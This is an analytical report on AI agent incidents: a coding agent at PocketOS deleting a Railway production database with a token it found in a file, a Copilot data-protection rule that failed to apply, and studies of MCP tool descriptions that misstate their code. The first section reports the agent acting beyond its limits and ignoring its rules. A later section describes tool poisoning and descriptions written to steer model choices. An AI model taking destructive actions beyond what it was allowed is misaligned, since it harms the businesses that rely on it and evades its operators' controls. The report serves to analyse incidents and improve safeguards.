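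His case against Railway is stronger. Railway let one request destroy a production volume, deleted the backups with it, and after 30 hours couldn't tell him whether recovery was possible. Abdelwahab's defence is that the API had always run commands from authenticated programs, and that customers' automated scripts relied on this. That explains the design, but Railway already gave people using the dashboard two days to change their minds, and customers need that delay at least as much when a script is faulty.

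Crane is less convincing on Railway's MCP server, which the company had promoted the day before the deletion. He warns that it uses the same all-powerful tokens. According to Abdelwahab, users log in through a browser and choose which projects to share, and the server's tokens are short-lived and never saved to disk. PocketOS's agent also didn't use this server. But Abdelwahab overstates the server's safety when he writes that its predefined tools make it "not possible for an agent to go rogue". An agent can misuse a tool it is allowed to call, and an agent that finds a token on disk can bypass the server, as this one did.

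PocketOS made mistakes too. It kept a live token in a file the agent could read. Crane says he would never have stored it had he known its scope, but even a token that could only manage domains would have let the agent take customers' web addresses offline. The company also had no recent backup outside Railway, although its customers couldn't operate without the database and the documentation included the warning about wiped volumes. Crane calls that warning "buried", which is fair, but a separate copy would have been cheap. Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres* guide lists storage at $0.015 per gigabyte a month. At that price, thirty daily copies of a 10-gigabyte backup file would cost $4.50 a month plus network charges.

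### What Railway recovered and changed

On 27 April, Crane posted that Cooper had told him the data was recovered. Abdelwahab writes that the customer is "back up with all their data". *'Rogue' AI agent from SF-based Cursor goes haywire, deletes database* (Leib, 2026) reports that Crane and Railway both confirmed the restoration.

Railway keeps what Abdelwahab calls "disaster backups" at another site in case hardware or a whole data centre fails, whether or not a customer has set up backups. Railway evidently restored PocketOS's data from these. So a usable copy existed while Crane was rebuilding bookings from emails, but he didn't know about it and Railway couldn't yet promise to restore it. Much of the harm came from the delay in restoring the data.

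Railway then extended the 48-hour grace period to deletions through the API, as Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced on 1 May. This is called a soft delete: the system marks data as deleted but keeps it for a set time. Abdelwahab adds that Railway now also delays deleting backups and will review how customers choose a token's scope. Two weeks later, Railway's *Changelog #0290* (2026) introduced point-in-time recovery for customers in its early-access programme. This feature continuously records changes to a database so that a customer can restore it as it was at a chosen moment, but the customer has to switch it on beforehand. Railway's API documentation still lists no token limited to managing domains.

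The new protection is narrower than Abdelwahab's post suggests. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, docrocket-mad (2026), a Railway customer who had lost business data to a command run inside the database, cited the PocketOS rescue and asked for the same help. The customer was told on Railway's forum that the safeguard covers volumes deleted through Railway, but not data deleted inside a volume that is still working. Another customer, nouvic (2026), in *Production PostgreSQL data loss, need recovery assistance*, lost data around 27 April, the day Crane announced the recovery of his data, and was told that Railway offers no "infrastructure-level snapshots". That reply seems to conflict with Abdelwahab's description of the disaster backups.

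The grace period also seems not to cover wiping a volume, which empties it without deleting it. In *Production Data Loss* (muckenhammer-create, 2026), a respondent drew this distinction for the poster, who had accidentally replaced a production volume in May. Railway still advises in its guide that only copies exported to another location survive the deletion of a volume or project.

### Which change would have prevented the loss

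Several changes would have helped PocketOS on 24 April, but they differ in what they would have saved.

| Change | Who could have made it | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| No token in files the agent can read | PocketOS | No deletion, unless the agent found other credentials |
| A token that permits only domain operations | Railway | Railway refuses the request, and nothing is lost |
| A person approves each command | PocketOS or Cursor | No deletion, if the person recognises the danger |
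| Soft delete in the API | Railway | An outage until someone restores the volume, with no data lost |
| A daily copy outside Railway | PocketOS | A longer outage and the loss of up to a day's bookings |
| A tested way to restore disaster backups | Railway | The same deletion, but an outage of hours instead of days |

Only the first three could have prevented the deletion itself, and the token limited to domains is the most dependable of them. It would have worked even with the token left in the wrong file and an agent that ignored its rules. Approval is less certain because the person asked to approve the command would have seen a web request with an unfamiliar ID, perhaps with a note from the agent that it was removing a staging volume. *Claude Code*'s automated checks, covered later, also have to judge commands from limited information.

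Soft delete would have spared PocketOS most of the harm, even though it wouldn't have stopped the agent. Crane noticed the deletion within minutes and could have reversed it right away. Soft delete also works whichever token a program uses and whatever the reason for the deletion. Crane asked instead for a confirmation that an agent can't complete alone, such as a code sent by text message. That would prevent the outage as well as the data loss but, unlike soft delete, would break legitimate scripts that delete volumes unattended.

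The software company Atlassian chose the same remedy after an accident that didn't involve AI. In April 2022, its staff ran a script to remove an old app, but the script contained the IDs of customers' entire sites. It deleted 883 sites in 23 minutes. According to Atlassian, colleagues had reviewed the script and checked which command it called, but not what the IDs referred to. The first fix on Atlassian's list was "universal 'soft deletes' across all systems".

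A soft delete helps only if somebody notices within the grace period. If the deletion happens on a Friday afternoon, a company that is closed at weekends could miss all 48 hours. A soft delete also protects only against deletion of the volume itself. An account token gives access to a project's stored settings, which normally include the database's password. An agent with that password could delete the tables inside the database, and the volume's grace period would not help recover them. A narrow token would have blocked this route too, but Railway's fix repairs only the fault that PocketOS ran into and leaves the token's excess scope in place.

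### How many similar cases there are

PocketOS is one of many reported cases. *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026), a review for the data security company Cyera, draws on 7,246 public records of AI incidents from September 2023 to May 2026, collected from incident databases, the security press, research and online forums. The reviewers used Claude Opus 4.7 to clean and sort the records, then checked the results by hand. They kept 344 cases relevant to enterprises, and in 188 of these an AI system caused harm without an outside attacker.

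The review counts 65 cases of deleted data or destroyed code, most of them involving coding agents that ran without a confirmation step. Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 cases between January and November 2025, and they link a sharp rise in reports from December to the spread of coding agents in companies. Growing press interest could also have contributed, since a deletion that would have gone unreported in early 2025 was news a year later.

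These figures show that the PocketOS incident wasn't a freak accident, but not how often agents cause damage. The 188 cases are 2.6% of the records collected, and those records are themselves reports of things going wrong. Calculating a rate would require the total number of tasks that agents carried out, including those that ended well, and the number of failures that companies kept to themselves, which the reviewers believe is large.

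The classification also has problems. The three main categories contain 59, 22 and 137 incidents, which add up to 218 rather than 188. Some incidents may belong to more than one category, but the review doesn't explain the difference. Some also fit the definition poorly. For example, the review counts an exposure of customer records at Sears as damage by an agent, although it traces the exposure to a database left open to the public. The entry on PocketOS states that some recent data was "permanently lost", although Crane and Railway had announced its recovery a month earlier. Cyera also sells products that protect companies against such damage, so it has a commercial interest in a high count. The figure of 65 deletions is best read as a rough count of published stories, some of which may rest on a single user's complaint.

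## Microsoft 365 Copilot, early 2026: a data-protection rule that did not work

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant in Microsoft's office software. Its chat feature, Copilot Chat, can answer questions using a user's mail and files. In January 2026, customers noticed that Copilot Chat was summarising emails labelled as confidential, although they had set a rule that forbade this. Unlike in the AWS incident, where someone had misconfigured a role, the customers' settings were correct. Microsoft traced the fault, numbered CW1226324, to an error in its own code.

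### What a label and a DLP rule are meant to do

According to Microsoft's documentation, an email or file can appear in a Copilot answer only if the person asking already has permission to see it. But John (2026), in *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke*, describes employees who can open far more than anyone intended, through sites shared with the whole company or group access that nobody has reviewed in years. Such files used to be fairly safe because finding them could take hours, but Copilot removes most of that effort.

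Companies therefore use sensitivity labels and data loss prevention (DLP) rules to keep some content away from Copilot. A sensitivity label is a mark such as "Confidential" on an email or document. Unless the label also encrypts the content, it doesn't stop Copilot by itself, so an administrator has to write a DLP rule to block Copilot from processing anything with that label. Copilot may still list a blocked item among its sources, but it shouldn't use the item's text.

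Bertram (2026), in *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP*, gives the example of an analyst who can open a library of confidential board papers because someone gave a project group access to it three years ago. When the analyst asks Copilot about the latest quarter, Copilot summarises the papers. With a DLP rule in place, Copilot should leave them out of its answer, but the analyst can still open them because the rule only restricts what Copilot may process.

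Between June and September 2025, Microsoft extended these rules to emails, according to a customer notice reproduced in itelio's *Restrict Microsoft 365 Copilot from processing emails with sensitivity labels* (2025). Organisations were already asking staff to rely on labels. Britain's National Health Service (NHS) told users in its *M365 Copilot and M365 Copilot Chat (Web) Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) that Copilot could access everything they could view except what they had labelled "Official Sensitive".

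### Dates, scope and what Microsoft did not disclose

In its advisory to customers, Microsoft blamed a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders despite their labels. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026), based on an affected customer's account, dates the first customer reports to 21 January and the advisory to 3 February.

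Microsoft identified the code issue and began deploying a patch within three hours of first logging the problem, according to a log of alerts cited in The Stack's *28 days later copilot is probably not ingesting confidential email anymore*. But on 20 February, thirty days after the first reports, the patch had reached only "the majority" of affected environments, according to TechInformed.

Few people noticed the advisory until the news site BleepingComputer reported on it two weeks later. The Stack suggests the bland wording was the reason, since the first alert said only that Copilot was "improperly summarizing email messages". An administrator could easily mistake that for a complaint about poor summaries.

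It isn't known when the fault began. A week after the advisory, Microsoft marked the problem as ongoing since 21 January, but The Stack points out that this could be the date of a faulty update or just the date of the first complaint. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros raises the possibility that the fault had always existed. The rule would then have failed for these two folders ever since Microsoft extended it to emails several months earlier.

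Other folders don't seem to have been affected. In a later statement, Microsoft described the emails as "authored by a user" and stored in the two folders in Outlook desktop. This probably understates the content involved. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* notes that sent messages presumably include whole threads. Copilot could therefore have summarised a colleague's confidential message quoted in the user's reply.

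Microsoft's public notices left out how many customers and emails were affected, according to TechInformed. Microsoft also didn't answer The Stack's questions about whether sensitive information had crossed boundaries inside organisations or left them. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros asked for a post-incident report, but Microsoft does not appear to have published one. Without the customer and email numbers, nobody outside the company can calculate the rule's miss rate. It may have been close to 100% for labelled mail in the two folders at an affected customer, but Microsoft hasn't confirmed that the rule failed every time.

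### Whether existing permission settles the matter

Microsoft wrote in a statement, which The Stack printed in full, that the fault did not give anyone "access to information they weren't already authorized to see" and that its "access controls and data protection policies remained intact".

Nothing published contradicts this claim about access. The emails were in the user's own folders, and Copilot searched them with the user's permissions. An employee who reads a summary of an email they wrote learns nothing new, and the harm was probably close to zero in most cases.

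However, the customers' rule forbade Copilot to process the content, regardless of who had permission to access it, and Copilot processed it anyway. The claim that data protection policies "remained intact" is true only in the sense that nobody had altered the rules, since Copilot did not follow them. Microsoft concedes this in the same statement, where it explains that Copilot is designed to exclude protected content.

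A user's permission to read an email also doesn't determine who may see a summary of it. Suppose a personnel manager has a labelled draft about redundancies, asks Copilot for an overview of the week's correspondence and pastes the answer into a report for the whole department. The manager was authorised to see everything in the summary, but the department wasn't, and the manager might overlook the sentence about redundancies in a summary of forty emails.

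Microsoft has a partial remedy for this. Since July 2026, files that Copilot generates have inherited the highest label in the data used. Kusenberg (2026) demonstrated this in *Copilot Created the Document* with an invented company acquisition. Copilot in Word had done the same since early 2024. This helps when Copilot creates the file, but it is less clear that it helps when a person copies two sentences into an unlabelled email.

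Microsoft's *Configure DLP Policies for M365 Copilot and Agent 365 Locations* also recommends DLP as protection in case an attacker takes over an account with broad permissions and uses Copilot to search for sensitive content. Access controls would not block the searches, because the attacker would have all the permissions of the account's owner. Even with the rule working, the attacker could open the emails one by one, so the rule slows such a search more than it prevents it. There is no public evidence that anyone exploited the fault this way, but it removed a protection that Microsoft had told customers to rely on.

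### Why checking the settings would not have revealed the fault

An administrator who reviewed the settings in late January would have found that the label and the rule were correct and that the rule was switched on. The defect was in Microsoft's code, which customers can't inspect.

Monitoring would not have helped much either. When a rule fails to recognise a labelled email, it reports no match, just as it would in a week when nobody asked about confidential mail. According to Microsoft's documentation, Copilot's audit log records that a search took place but leaves out the prompt and the response. An administrator would need some reason to look for those, and would have to use separate tools such as eDiscovery, which companies use to collect records for legal cases.

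Encrypting the emails would not have provided a second safeguard. Copilot can use the text of an encrypted item only if the user has the EXTRACT right, which permits copying. The person who applies the encryption always keeps this right, and Microsoft states that Copilot can always return such content to them. Bertram's claim that a label that encrypts without granting EXTRACT "blocks summarization everywhere" is therefore wrong for mail that users encrypted themselves. Many labelled emails in Sent Items and Drafts would be of this kind, so the DLP rule that failed was the only one of the two safeguards that could have kept them from Copilot.

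Redmond (2026) describes a milder case from later in the year in *Why Some DLP Policies Need Days to Start Working*. Redmond tested new rules, including one to keep external email from Copilot. Here too the settings looked correct, and Microsoft's administration portal showed that synchronisation was complete, but the rules blocked nothing for days. Microsoft documents a delay of up to four hours for changes to rules that cover Copilot. A company that switched on such a rule in the morning and trusted the portal could have let Copilot process the content for the rest of the week.

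### A test with planted messages

Microsoft 365 for IT Pros tested the rule after the repair had reached its account. The tester sent a message labelled "Confidential" about a fictitious Project Bunny, then asked Copilot Chat about the project. Copilot answered that it had found a reference but could not disclose the content. This simple test would probably have exposed the fault in January, since sent messages normally end up in Sent Items. Microsoft could have run it before release and protected every customer at once.

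A company can turn this into a regular check. For example, it could set up a test account under the same rules as its staff and plant two messages in each of six folders: Inbox, Sent Items, Drafts, Archive, Deleted Items and one user-created folder. One message in each pair would have the confidential label and contain an invented fact, such as "Project Heron will cost 48,213 euros". The other would have no label and give a figure for a different invented project. Every morning, someone would ask Copilot for all twelve figures.

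An unusual figure is useful because the model can't produce it by chance. It belongs in the body of the message, since Copilot may still cite a blocked item by its title. Each message also needs its own figure, so that a leaked figure can be traced to its folder.

The unlabelled message shows whether Copilot can find anything in the folder. In an earlier test of a different label setting, described in Practical 365's *Blocking Access to File Content in Different Ways*, labelled documents seemed to be blocked until Microsoft's search index was updated, and then the chat found them. Without an unlabelled message for comparison, a tester could mistake a slow index for a working safeguard.

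| Figure in the labelled message | Figure in the unlabelled message | Conclusion for that folder |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld | Returned | The rule worked on this attempt |
| Returned | Returned | The rule failed |
| Withheld | Not found | The test is invalid, perhaps because the index is behind |
| Returned | Not found | The rule failed, and the search is unreliable too |

During the fault, the test would presumably have given the result in the second row for Sent Items and Drafts. A company that had run the test daily since the autumn would also have known when the fault began.

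One test without a leak is weak evidence that the rule works, because a language model's answers vary and a defect may appear only some of the time. If a faulty rule leaks the figure in 10% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, a single question has a 90% chance of missing the fault. The chance of at least one leak in n attempts is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 52% after a week of daily questions and 96% after thirty days. Asking several times each morning, in different words, would reveal the fault sooner.

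Even a thorough version of this test would miss some faults. Microsoft's statement mentioned Outlook desktop, so a script that creates the messages some other way might never trigger a defect like this one. Freshly planted messages would not reveal a fault that affects only older mail. Copilot could also leak the gist of a message without the figure, for example by mentioning that Project Heron is expensive, and a script that searches for "48,213" would record a pass. The test also misses leaks of unlabelled sensitive mail, which is common in real mailboxes.

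### Where the same label has different effects

To judge the results, a tester has to know what the rule is supposed to cover, and this is less than the word "Confidential" suggests. Microsoft documents several gaps:

| Content | Documented limit |
|---|---|
| Emails sent before 1 January 2025 | The DLP rule doesn't cover them |
| Calendar invitations | The DLP rule doesn't cover them |
| Files that a user uploads into a prompt | DLP can't scan their contents |
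| Messages in a Teams channel whose team has a label | The messages don't inherit the team's label |
| Labelled files that Channel Agent, a separate assistant in Teams, summarises | A DLP rule can't prevent the summary |

The NHS's sentence to its staff left out such exceptions, although the same policy did give separate instructions for sensitive Teams meetings.

A second control with a similar aim is a label setting called BlockContentAnalysisServices. It keeps Copilot from using a labelled file's content inside Word, Excel and PowerPoint, but not in Teams or Copilot Chat. In early 2025, a preview version of the DLP rule had the opposite gap. Microsoft acknowledged at the time that Copilot Chat would refuse to summarise a labelled document, but Copilot would summarise it if the user asked from inside the document. An administrator who had tested one control could easily have drawn the wrong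 conclusion about the other. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Extends Sensitivity Label Block for Connected Services* (2026) explains that administrators cannot see the label setting in the portal where they edit labels and have to look it up with PowerShell, a command-line tool.

Petri's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails Despite DLP Safeguards* attributes the January fault to these inconsistencies. This seems mistaken, because the affected customers had a DLP rule that was supposed to work in Copilot Chat, and Microsoft blamed its failure on a code error. Reading the manual can tell a customer about the documented gaps, but it would not have helped with this fault.

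Microsoft has been closing some of the gaps. According to itelio's *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files*, Microsoft planned to extend the DLP rule between April and June 2026 to Office files in all storage locations, including a user's own device. WindowsForum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026) reports that Microsoft plans to add a control for unlabeled sensitive content in January 2027, initially for answers from Copilot's Cowork feature.

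## Tool descriptions that are vague, incomplete or wrong: what studies of public servers found

Microsoft's customers couldn't see the code that failed to apply their rule. A language model can't see a tool's code either, so it has to choose tools by their names, descriptions and inputs. If a description is wrong, a tool that seems to fit the user's request can do something the user never wanted.

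MCP has no built-in way to check a tool's description against its code. In 2026, several groups of researchers compared the two on thousands of public servers and found that about one tool in ten had a description that didn't match its code. In other experiments, wording had a large effect on which tool a model picked. How much harm results is mostly unknown.

### What counts as an inconsistent description

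The most precise definition comes from Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*. They treat the name, the text and the input list together as the description. They then compare it with the code in two respects: the tool's function, and its effects on its surroundings, such as changed files or data sent elsewhere. A description is inconsistent if

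claimed function ≠ actual function, or actual effects ⊈ declared effects

The described function must exactly match what the tool does, so a description fails if it overstates or understates that function. But the tool's effects only have to stay within what the developer declared. If the developer declares that a tool may write a log file and it never does, the description still passes.

Shi and colleagues divide inconsistencies into seven subtypes and illustrate them with a tool for searching files:

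| Subtype | Description | What the code does |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared functionality | "Search local files by name" | Also searches cloud storage and adds the matches |
| Overclaimed functionality | "Search local and cloud files by name" | Searches local files only |
| Misclaimed functionality | "Search local files by name" | Deletes the named file |
| Ambiguous functionality | "Process local files" | Searches local files by name |
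| Resource overconsumption | "Search local files by name" | Builds an index of the whole disk, then searches |
| State mutation | "Search local files by name" | Changes the folder's permissions to 777, then searches |
| Data leakage | "Search local files by name" | Searches, and uploads the search term to an outside server |

The permission change is the hardest of these to notice because the user gets correct search results that contain no trace of it. On Unix-like systems, the code 777 lets every account on the computer list a folder and add or delete files in it, and this access remains after the assistant has finished. In the earlier example of a shared folder with signed contracts, an assistant asked only to find a contract could let every account on the computer delete the files in that folder.

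The subtypes overlap. A tool that searches cloud storage has to send the file name to the cloud provider, so it could also count as data leakage. The researchers counted each case under its main subtype.

The definition also doesn't distinguish between minor and serious mismatches. One of the paper's examples is a weather tool that stores the cities a user asks about, perhaps to personalise later answers. Many users wouldn't mind, but the tool still counts as inconsistent.

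### How often descriptions and code disagree

Shi and colleagues took an existing collection of servers from several MCP marketplaces and kept the 2,214 written in Python. These contained 19,200 tools, each with a description to compare against its code. Their checking program flagged 1,907 of the tools (9.93%) as inconsistent.

This percentage includes 2,170 tools that had no description. MCP's Python kit can take a tool's description from a comment the developer writes at the top of a function. If there is no comment, the model gets only the tool's name and inputs. Of the 17,030 tools with a description, 11.20% had an inconsistent one. About 21% of all the tools had either an inconsistent description or none.

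Overclaimed functionality was the most common subtype, at 35.4% of cases. The researchers suggest that many developers describe features they intend to build. Undeclared side effects made up 24.8% of cases, about 470 tools, or just under 3% of the tools with a description. Side effects such as opening a folder or uploading data can do damage, whereas a missing feature, such as a promised cloud search, usually wastes the user's time. The share of dangerous tools could exceed 3%, because a tool that deletes a file instead of finding it counts as misclaimed functionality rather than an undeclared side effect.

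Inconsistent tools were concentrated in a minority of servers. About 35% of servers had at least one, but the 183 servers (8.27%) with three or more accounted for 60.3% of all cases. Developers probably repeat the same habits and templates across their tools.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Don't believe everything you read*, had earlier compared the code of 10,240 servers with documents such as the README file and found substantial mismatches in about 13% of the servers. A person may read these documents before installing a server, but the model doesn't normally receive them. In one case, the documentation for a server connected to the Longport trading interface left out the functions for placing and cancelling orders. The model might still get a clear description of `submit_order`, in which case only the person who installed the server would be misled.

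The 13% can't be compared directly with the 35% of servers in the later study. Li and colleagues counted a server only if less than 80% of its functions matched the documentation, and they ignored overclaiming. Shi and colleagues counted any server with at least one inconsistent tool.

### How the checker works and what it misses

Shi and colleagues' program, DCIChecker, checks a tool without running it. It first gathers the tool's code, starting with the function that runs when the model calls the tool and following calls to other functions in the same project, up to three levels deep. It also lists sensitive operations such as network requests and file deletions.

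The language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 then compares this code with the description twice, once with a prompt to judge whether they are consistent and once with a prompt to judge whether they are inconsistent. If the two answers differ, even only on the subtype, the model receives both explanations in a third prompt and decides.

Asking twice helps because the model's answer depends heavily on how the question is worded. The researchers labelled 400 real tools by hand and found that the prompt about consistency alone caught only 47% of the inconsistent descriptions. The opposite prompt caught all of them, but about 21% of its flags were wrong. With all three prompts, the checker caught 97.5%, and only 4% of its flags were wrong.

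However, the 97.5% doesn't apply to the full collection, because flagged tools made up half of the sample but only about one in nine of all tools with a description. The researchers picked 200 tools that the checker flagged and 200 that it passed. Eight of the flagged tools turned out to be consistent, and five of the passed tools turned out to be inconsistent.

Five misses in 200 is 2.5%. If the same share holds for all 15,123 tools that the checker passed, it missed about 380 inconsistent ones. It correctly flagged about 1,830, so there would be about 2,200 inconsistent tools in total, and the checker would have missed about 17% of them, not 2.5%. About 13% of the tools with a description would then be inconsistent. Because these estimates are based on only five misses, the number of missed tools could plausibly be anywhere from 120 to 870.

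Other programs did much worse on the same sample, which contained 197 inconsistent tools. Agent Scan, a security scanner for agents and MCP servers, flagged 50 of them, and MCP-Shield flagged 21. These scanners look for signs of attack or insecure code, so a company that scans its servers with one of them learns little about whether the tool descriptions are true.

### The chance of connecting at least one inconsistent tool

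If an assistant has 30 tools, and each independently has a 9.93% chance of having an inconsistent description, the chance that at least one description is inconsistent is 1 − 0.9007³⁰, or about 96%.

The true figure is lower because people install whole servers. The servers in this collection averaged between eight and nine tools, so 30 tools would come from three or four servers. If each server has a 35% chance of containing an inconsistent tool, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.65³, or 73%, with three servers and 1 − 0.65⁴, or 82%, with four.

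The average number of inconsistent tools is about three whether or not they are clustered on a few servers. Clustering makes it more likely that a company has none, but also that it has a server with many. It also makes the problem easier to manage, since removing one bad server may remove most of the inconsistent tools.

Companies also don't choose servers at random. Li and colleagues found that severe mismatches were largely absent from the most popular servers, although some widely used ones still had inaccurate documentation. A company that installs only well-known servers probably faces a lower risk than these percentages suggest, but neither study gives a figure for the servers a typical company installs.

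### How wording affects the model's choice

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Docs to Descriptions*, studied the quality of descriptions more broadly, on 10,831 servers collected by March 2025. They used the model GPT-4o mini to find problems and sort them into categories, and grouped 18 kinds of defect under four dimensions of quality. They then tested how each dimension affects the choice of tool:

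| Dimension | What it requires | A frequent defect | Chosen if good | Chosen if poor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Clear purpose and conditions for use | Repeated tool name (7,894 cases) | 17.8% | 6.2% |
| Accuracy | Agreement with the code | Wrong meaning given for an input (3,449) | 15.9% | 7.1% |
| Completeness | Inputs, results and side effects all covered | No account of what the tool returns (3,093) | 14.3% | 8.4% |
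| Conciseness | No clutter | Irrelevant details (2,904) | 10.6% | 9.1% |

The counts are rough. GPT-4o mini was a small model even in 2025, and the paper reports no hand check of its labels. The paper also presents some counts as numbers of servers and others as numbers of tools. The researchers equate the 7,894 repeated names with about 73% of servers, which would be right only if each came from a different server.

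Repeated tool names are also less of a problem than they sound, because two servers that both offer `read_file` can confuse a model only if someone connects both, and even then their descriptions may differ. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, examined 2,766 tools from randomly chosen servers in the official MCP registry, a public catalogue, and found that only ten (0.4%) were exact repeats in both name and description.

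Describing an input's meaning wrongly is more dangerous. Suppose a developer describes a backup tool's input as the number of days to keep old copies, but the code treats the number as hours. If the user asks to keep copies for 30 days, the model enters 30 and the tool deletes every copy older than 30 hours. A format check would not catch this, because the call is in the correct format. Afsar found no serious format errors in the input lists of any of the 2,766 tools, but that finding doesn't cover whether the inputs' meanings were described correctly.

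To test how descriptions affect tool choice, Wang and colleagues had a language model write several descriptions of the same code for each of ten kinds of server, varying one dimension at a time. They replaced the tool names with random identifiers so that only the descriptions could affect the choice. GPT-4o mini then picked a tool for each of 1,000 requests, which ranged from "Read file" to detailed instructions. Of the dimensions varied, functionality had the largest effect, raising the selection rate by 11.6 percentage points, and its effect was greatest for the shortest requests.

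A model that can't see the code can't check whether a description is accurate, so the 8.8-point gain for accurate descriptions must come from how they are worded, probably from their more precise accounts of the inputs. A false description written with the same precision would presumably produce as large a gain.

In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues collected ten groups of five real servers with equivalent functions and rewrote the description of one server in each group to meet their standard. GPT-4o mini picked the rewritten server for 72% of requests, against their baseline of 20%, the rate expected from random choice. They did not measure how often the model picked that server before the rewrite, so part of the 52-point difference could have existed already. But the rewritten server's share was between 65% and 81% in all ten groups, and it is unlikely that the researchers happened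 to choose the server the model already picked most often every time.

A smaller change can have a similar effect. In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) added a single sentence to the description of one of two competing tools. GPT-4.1 then used the edited tool 7.48 times as often as the original, or in about 88% of calls, and the small open model Qwen2.5-7B used it 7.84 times as often. When two tools were identical, their order in the list also affected which one the models chose.

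These experiments used models from 2024 and 2025. Current models may be less easily influenced, but they still depend on text that the tool's developer controls.

### Effects on choice and effects on security

When a model picks the better-described of two equivalent tools, harm follows only if, during a real task, the chosen tool does something damaging that its description left out. None of these studies measured how often that happens.

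Shi and colleagues illustrate the possible harm with cases they found by reading code, without running the tools against live systems. One tool submits orders to the cryptocurrency exchange MAX. According to its description, "a confirmation prompt requires explicit user approval" before an order goes through, but the code submits the order immediately. The developer may have expected the assistant's own program to ask for approval. If an administrator then switches off that program's permission prompt because the tool seems to have one already, orders go through without the user being asked to confirm them.

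Another tool is described as able to "execute SQL queries safely" on a salary database. Its code runs any database command it receives and saves the changes, so a model could alter or delete salary records through a tool that appears restricted. The word "safely" could mislead the person who approves the tool as easily as it could mislead the model.

Some cases are more debatable. One tool has the description "Convert local PDF file to Markdown using OCR" but uploads the file to an outside service. The researchers read this as a false claim that the conversion happens on the user's computer. But "local" could simply refer to where the file is stored, in which case the description isn't false. Leaving out the upload matters either way, since a company might let an assistant use this tool to convert confidential contracts.

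Undeclared effects probably matter more now than when MCP was new. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) cites Stein's analysis of 177,436 public tools. Stein found that tools that directly change something outside the model rose from 27% to 65% of tool use between November 2024 and February 2026. An assistant can cause damage in more ways by misunderstanding one of these tools than by misunderstanding one that only looks things up.

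To estimate residual risk, a company would need to know how many calls go to inconsistent tools and how many of those calls do damage. The 9.93% is a share of tools, and an inconsistent tool does no harm if nobody calls it. To get the missing numbers, researchers would have to run agents on realistic tasks with inconsistent tools in a test environment and record what changed.

### Honest errors and malicious descriptions

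Most ordinary causes of inconsistency involve no bad intent. A developer may change the code without updating the description, copy a description from another tool, or leave out a side effect that seems too minor to mention. In the study by Shi and colleagues, one tool was described as providing weather forecasts, but its code looked up exchange rates, apparently because of a copying mistake.

A malicious developer can exploit the same gap by describing a harmless function and hiding a harmful one in the code. From outside, this can look exactly like carelessness. Shi and colleagues don't attribute intent to individual developers or estimate how many of the 1,907 cases were deliberate. Most were probably honest mistakes, because most involved overclaiming, and a tool that does less than its description claims gives an attacker little.

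A tool description can also mislead because it is promotional, rather than mistaken or malicious. The experiments on tool choice suggest that developers can win users by praising their own tools in the description. An assistant may then choose the best-advertised tool over the most suitable one.

Attackers can also misuse a description that matches the tool's code. In tool poisoning, a form of prompt injection, the description contains instructions aimed at the model, as in Microsoft's example of the invoice tool. Comparing the description with the code may then reveal nothing wrong. *Jumping the line* (2025), a blog post by the security company Trail of Bits, points out that the description reaches the model as soon as someone connects the server, before the model has called any tool. The description can therefore influence what the model does with other tools, even if a permission prompt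 for its own tool never appears.

Mistaken and malicious descriptions need different remedies. Developers will usually correct a mistake when told about it, but a malicious developer may change the description after it passes a review. Microsoft's advice to review every change therefore matters most for malicious descriptions.

### Rewriting descriptions

Rewriting descriptions has the best evidence of a practical benefit, but the benefit is modest. Hasan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!*, found at least one defect in 97.1% of the descriptions of 856 tools on 103 servers. That share is far higher than the 10% that Shi and colleagues found, because a description can be unclear or incomplete without contradicting the code. More than half of the descriptions didn't clearly state the tool's purpose.

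When Hasan and colleagues rewrote the descriptions, the share of tasks that agents completed rose by a median of 5.85 percentage points. The agents also took 67.46% more steps, and results got worse in 16.67% of cases.

If the extra steps are tool calls and the share of dangerous calls stays the same, expected harm rises by two thirds. Better descriptions should lower that share, but Hasan and colleagues measured task success, so it is unclear which effect is larger.

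Rewriting can also make an inaccurate description more persuasive. If someone rewrites a vague description without reading the code, the result may be clear but false, and models may often choose a tool they rarely chose before. Wang and colleagues warn that rewritten descriptions must match what the server does and not overstate it.

*Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) proposes adding security information to tool descriptions to reduce flaws in which unchecked input reaches a sensitive operation. This may help a model avoid unsafe inputs, but it can't force it to, just as the written rules at PocketOS didn't stop the agent there.

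### Checking descriptions against code

A checker such as DCIChecker finds most inconsistencies and raises few false alarms. At a company with 30 described tools, it would flag three or four, which an engineer could read in an afternoon. By contrast, Afsar cites research on MCP security scanners in which manual review confirmed fewer than half of the sampled alerts.

Some inconsistent tools would still pass the check. If 2.5% of the tools that pass are inconsistent, the roughly 27 remaining tools have about an even chance of including at least one, assuming independence. Clustering would lower this chance, as it did before. Most errors in the collection behind these numbers were also probably honest mistakes, and a developer trying to deceive the checker might well succeed more often.

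Checking a tool description requires the server's code, which many companies don't have. By Afsar's count, 49.7% of the 24,135 servers in the registry in August 2026 were available only as remote services, up from 42.6% five weeks earlier. Even if the developer of a remote server publishes its code, customers can't easily confirm that the server runs that version.

Shi and colleagues want registries to require proof of consistency before listing a server. The official registry is poorly equipped for this because its record format has no place for tool definitions. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) examined all 72,606 version records there in August 2026 and found no definitions in any of them. The registry's operators would have to start each server to get its list of tools. When Afsar tried this with 400 randomly chosen servers, without repairing any or supplying passwords, only 195 responded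 properly.

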